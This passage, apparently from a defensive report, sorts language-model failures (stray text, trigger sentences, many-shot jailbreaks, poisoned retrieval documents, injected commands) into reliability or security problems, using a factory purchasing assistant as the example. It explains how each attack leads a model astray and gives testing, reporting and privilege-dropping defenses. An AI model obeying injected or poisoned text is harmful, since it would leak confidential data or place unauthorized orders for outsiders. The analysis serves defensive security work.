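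4. **Can the attacker choose the outcome?** Causing any error at all is easier than causing a particular one.
5. **Does a consequential action follow?** An order or a payment is more serious than a sentence that someone will check.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, it is a reliability problem. If all three answers are yes, it is a security problem, and the answers to the last two indicate how serious it is. An attacker does not always need to control the model's answer, since a decoy puzzle can damage availability without changing it.

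| Text | Outsider can supply it | Crosses a trust boundary | More errors than usual | Outcome can be chosen | Consequential action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray text | No | No | Often, if on topic | No | If the system acts on its answers | Reliability problem |
| Trigger sentences | Yes | Yes, from a web page or form | Slightly, in some tests | Rarely | If the system acts on its answers | Not yet shown to be a security problem |
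| Many-shot examples | Usually only the user | Yes, if they defeat the operator's rules | Yes, without good defenses | Yes | Usually only a forbidden answer | Misuse of the model |
| Poisoned documents | Yes, if outsiders can write to the source | Yes, if the source should not settle the question | Yes, once retrieved | Yes | If the system acts on its answers | Security problem in the retrieval system |
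| Injected commands | Yes | Yes | Yes, but rarely in the newest models | Yes | If the model has tools | Security problem in the application |

### Stray text and trigger sentences

A CVE entry for the canteen menu that distracted the model would not help other companies, because none of them has the same menu among the same twenty documents. An ordinary bug report is enough if it includes the question, the documents and the results of several runs. Tests should measure the effect on the worst-affected questions as well as the average effect. Passing fewer documents to the model would lower the risk.

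An accident can still cause a security incident. If an old memo about a strike caused an agent to send Halvorsen the factory's price limit, confidential information would have leaked even though nobody attacked. NIST's definitions that include accidental triggers fit this case well. The weakness would be that the agent was free to send the information, and the memo would only have triggered that weakness.

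Trigger sentences fail mainly on the third question, since even the most harmful one only doubled DeepSeek R1's low error rate. A tester would need about 1,500 independent attempts with the sentence and 1,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1.5%. About ten of each would be enough for a command that raised the rate to 60%. Someone who reports a trigger sentence to a model's developer should therefore include the number of attempts, because a screenshot of one wrong answer proves very little.

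The result could change with the task, because a hint can sometimes steer a model toward a chosen error. A sentence that reliably produced errors in Halvorsen's favor would meet the conditions in the first four questions and should be reported as a security issue.

### Many-shot examples

The user is usually the one who fills a context with hundreds of examples, and Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by users separately from attacks by third parties. In a user's attack, the security boundary is between the user and the operator or developer whose rules the user wants to break, so a buyer who fools only their own assistant has not crossed it.

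Safety training resembles the imperfect protections described in the CVE rules, so a new set of examples that gets around it would probably not merit a CVE number. The developer still needs to know about it, and a reporting channel for jailbreaks is the natural place to report it. Tests should use the longest context the product accepts, because resistance to a few examples is weak evidence of resistance to hundreds. Operators can limit input length and remove fake conversation turns.

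The classification changes if suppliers can submit the past ratings that an AI judge uses as examples. The security problem would then be in how the operator collects ratings, and the operator would fix it by reviewing them before the judge uses them.

### Poisoned documents and injected commands

The best person to notify about a poisoned document is whoever can block the route it came in by. If Halvorsen could write to the factory's private document store, the store has an ordinary access flaw, which should be reported to the store's vendor. If a public chatbot repeats Halvorsen's ranking of itself as the best supplier, there may be no access flaw to fix. That case fits OWASP's misinformation category better, and a complaint about the answer may help more than a vulnerability report.

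The source of the text also matters in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalog of the types of weakness behind individual flaws. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident center, has an entry on applications that fail to make input safe before putting it in a prompt. The entry cautions that a different one may be needed when the main concern is third-party text that the application should not have trusted. Cleaning up the wording of Halvorsen's page would not help if the application should not have used that page to settle the question.

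Tests of poisoned documents should use a document store of realistic size and measure both retrieval and the model's answer. Requiring the buyer's approval for orders that depend on outside claims would limit the damage in the purchasing assistant.

A report of an injected command is most useful when it shows what the command caused the model to do. An e-mail sent to an outsider's address, for example, is clear evidence of a breach, while an odd sentence in a summary may be harmless. Tests should let an attacker adapt to the defense and try repeatedly. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it, because defenses that look strong at first often fail against new attacks.

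For system design, David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading Halvorsen's page, the assistant could then do only what Halvorsen may do, such as submit an offer. It could not place an order or read the factory's price limit.

The rule would prevent much useful work if one assistant did everything, so the factory would have to divide the job. One model could read outside pages and fill in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software could check the form before any component that can place orders used it. David C also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may be visible. He advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for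 a language model.
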